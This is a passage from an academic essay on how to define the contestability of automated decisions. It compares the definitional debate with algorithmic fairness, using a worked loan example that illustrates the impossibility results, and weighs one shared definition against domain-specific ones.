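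Gallie also required the rival uses to come from an original example that everyone accepts as authoritative. An appeal to a court is the obvious candidate, but it suits Lyons and colleagues' work better than that of Hirsch and colleagues, who wanted therapists to question a score while using the software. Gallie also expected each side to know that others dispute its use of the word and to defend its own use against theirs. Huang and Grote do this when they argue for a narrower definition than that of Alfrink and colleagues. But the word was new to some of the experts in Schmude and colleagues' study, so they could hardly have been defending a rival use of it.

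On balance, much of the disagreement looks like ordinary ambiguity, which researchers could reduce by using different words for a wrong decision, a usable appeal and a well-governed system. Some disagreement would remain over fairness, such as whether a lender may hold parental leave against an applicant. Fairness is more plausibly an essentially contested concept, and any definition that depends on good grounds will be open to the same dispute.

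### What happened with fairness

Researchers in algorithmic fairness, by contrast, produced many exact definitions, then proved that some of them usually cannot be satisfied at the same time. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan published one such proof in 2016, and Alexandra Chouldechova published another around the same time.

For example, a lender might have 100 applicants in each of two groups. In group A, 80 would repay, and in group B, 40 would.

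| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 80 | 40 |
| Approved applicants who repay | 72 (90%) | 36 (90%) |
| Repayers approved | 72 of 80 (90%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Defaulters approved | 8 of 20 (40%) | 4 of 60 (7%) |

The lender treats the groups equally by two measures. An approval is equally reliable in both, and people who would repay have the same chance of a loan. But someone who would default is six times as likely to get a loan in group A. This follows from arithmetic. Let r be the share of a group who would repay, t the share of repayers approved, and v the share of approved applicants who repay. The share of defaulters approved is then

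[r / (1 − r)] × t × [(1 − v) / v].

If t and v are the same for both groups but r differs, the result must differ too, unless the lender approves no defaulters or no repayers. Someone therefore has to choose which kind of equality matters most.

Contestability has no exact equivalent of this. A lender can correct wrong figures, listen to arguments, publish its rules and open an appeals office all at once. The nearest equivalent is a conflict between two of the definitions. Suppose a challenge succeeds only when the lender has made an error, and one lender never makes any. Under Freiesleben and colleagues' definition, none of that lender's decisions is epistemically contestable, which is ideal. But the lender fails Moreira and colleagues' system-level condition, which requires at least one successful challenge. The conflict is easy to remove, for example by requiring only that well-founded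 challenges succeed.

Fairness research gives some reason for optimism, because it made progress without agreeing on a single definition. Each definition was exact enough for others to test against it, so researchers could see that the remaining choice was about values. Definitions of contestability are not yet precise enough for much work of this kind, and they more often address different questions than give competing answers to the same one.

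Even an exact definition of contestability could be unhelpful to Ana if it measured the lender's system and ignored the decision to refuse her. Fairness statistics have a similar limit. *Am I Being Treated Fairly?* (2025) asks whether all the research on fairness, explainability and accountability can answer the question in its title for an individual citizen. A table of approval rates can't answer it alone because, as Huang and Grote point out, a model may perform similarly across groups and still discriminate against one person.

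### One definition or several?

The main arguments for a shared definition concern compliance and measurement. Lyons and colleagues noted in 2021 that there was little guidance on what contestability requires, and Moreira and colleagues argue that practitioners still don't know how to meet their obligations. Without a shared definition, one lender could call its system contestable because it corrects applicants' files, and another because it consults borrowers about the model. A regulator couldn't say which system was more contestable, or whether either had improved. A lender could also choose whichever definition it already met.

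Different settings need different forms of contestability. Moreira and colleagues observe that some systems, such as trading software, act faster than a person can react, so people can challenge their decisions only afterwards. They also want a human to be able to override a self-driving car immediately, since an appeal after a crash would be of little use. A loan applicant needs someone to read their payslip within a reasonable time, but doesn't need an instant override or a review of every calculation. Moreira and colleagues recommend that future work adapt their general framework to particular domains.

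Local definitions can work, and US legislators have already used one for billing errors in the Fair Credit Billing Act. A similar law on automated lending could cover wrong figures in an applicant's file and leave disputes over parental leave to discrimination law.

Local definitions are probably sufficient when one organisation makes the decision and one law governs it. They are riskier when several organisations are involved, as in the SCHUFA case. A credit bureau's definition might let Ana contest only the accuracy of the data behind her score, while her bank's might let her contest the loan refusal but not the score. She could then win against the bureau and still not get the loan. To prevent this, at least one of the definitions would have to require the bank to reconsider her application when the score changed, though the two would not have to be identical.
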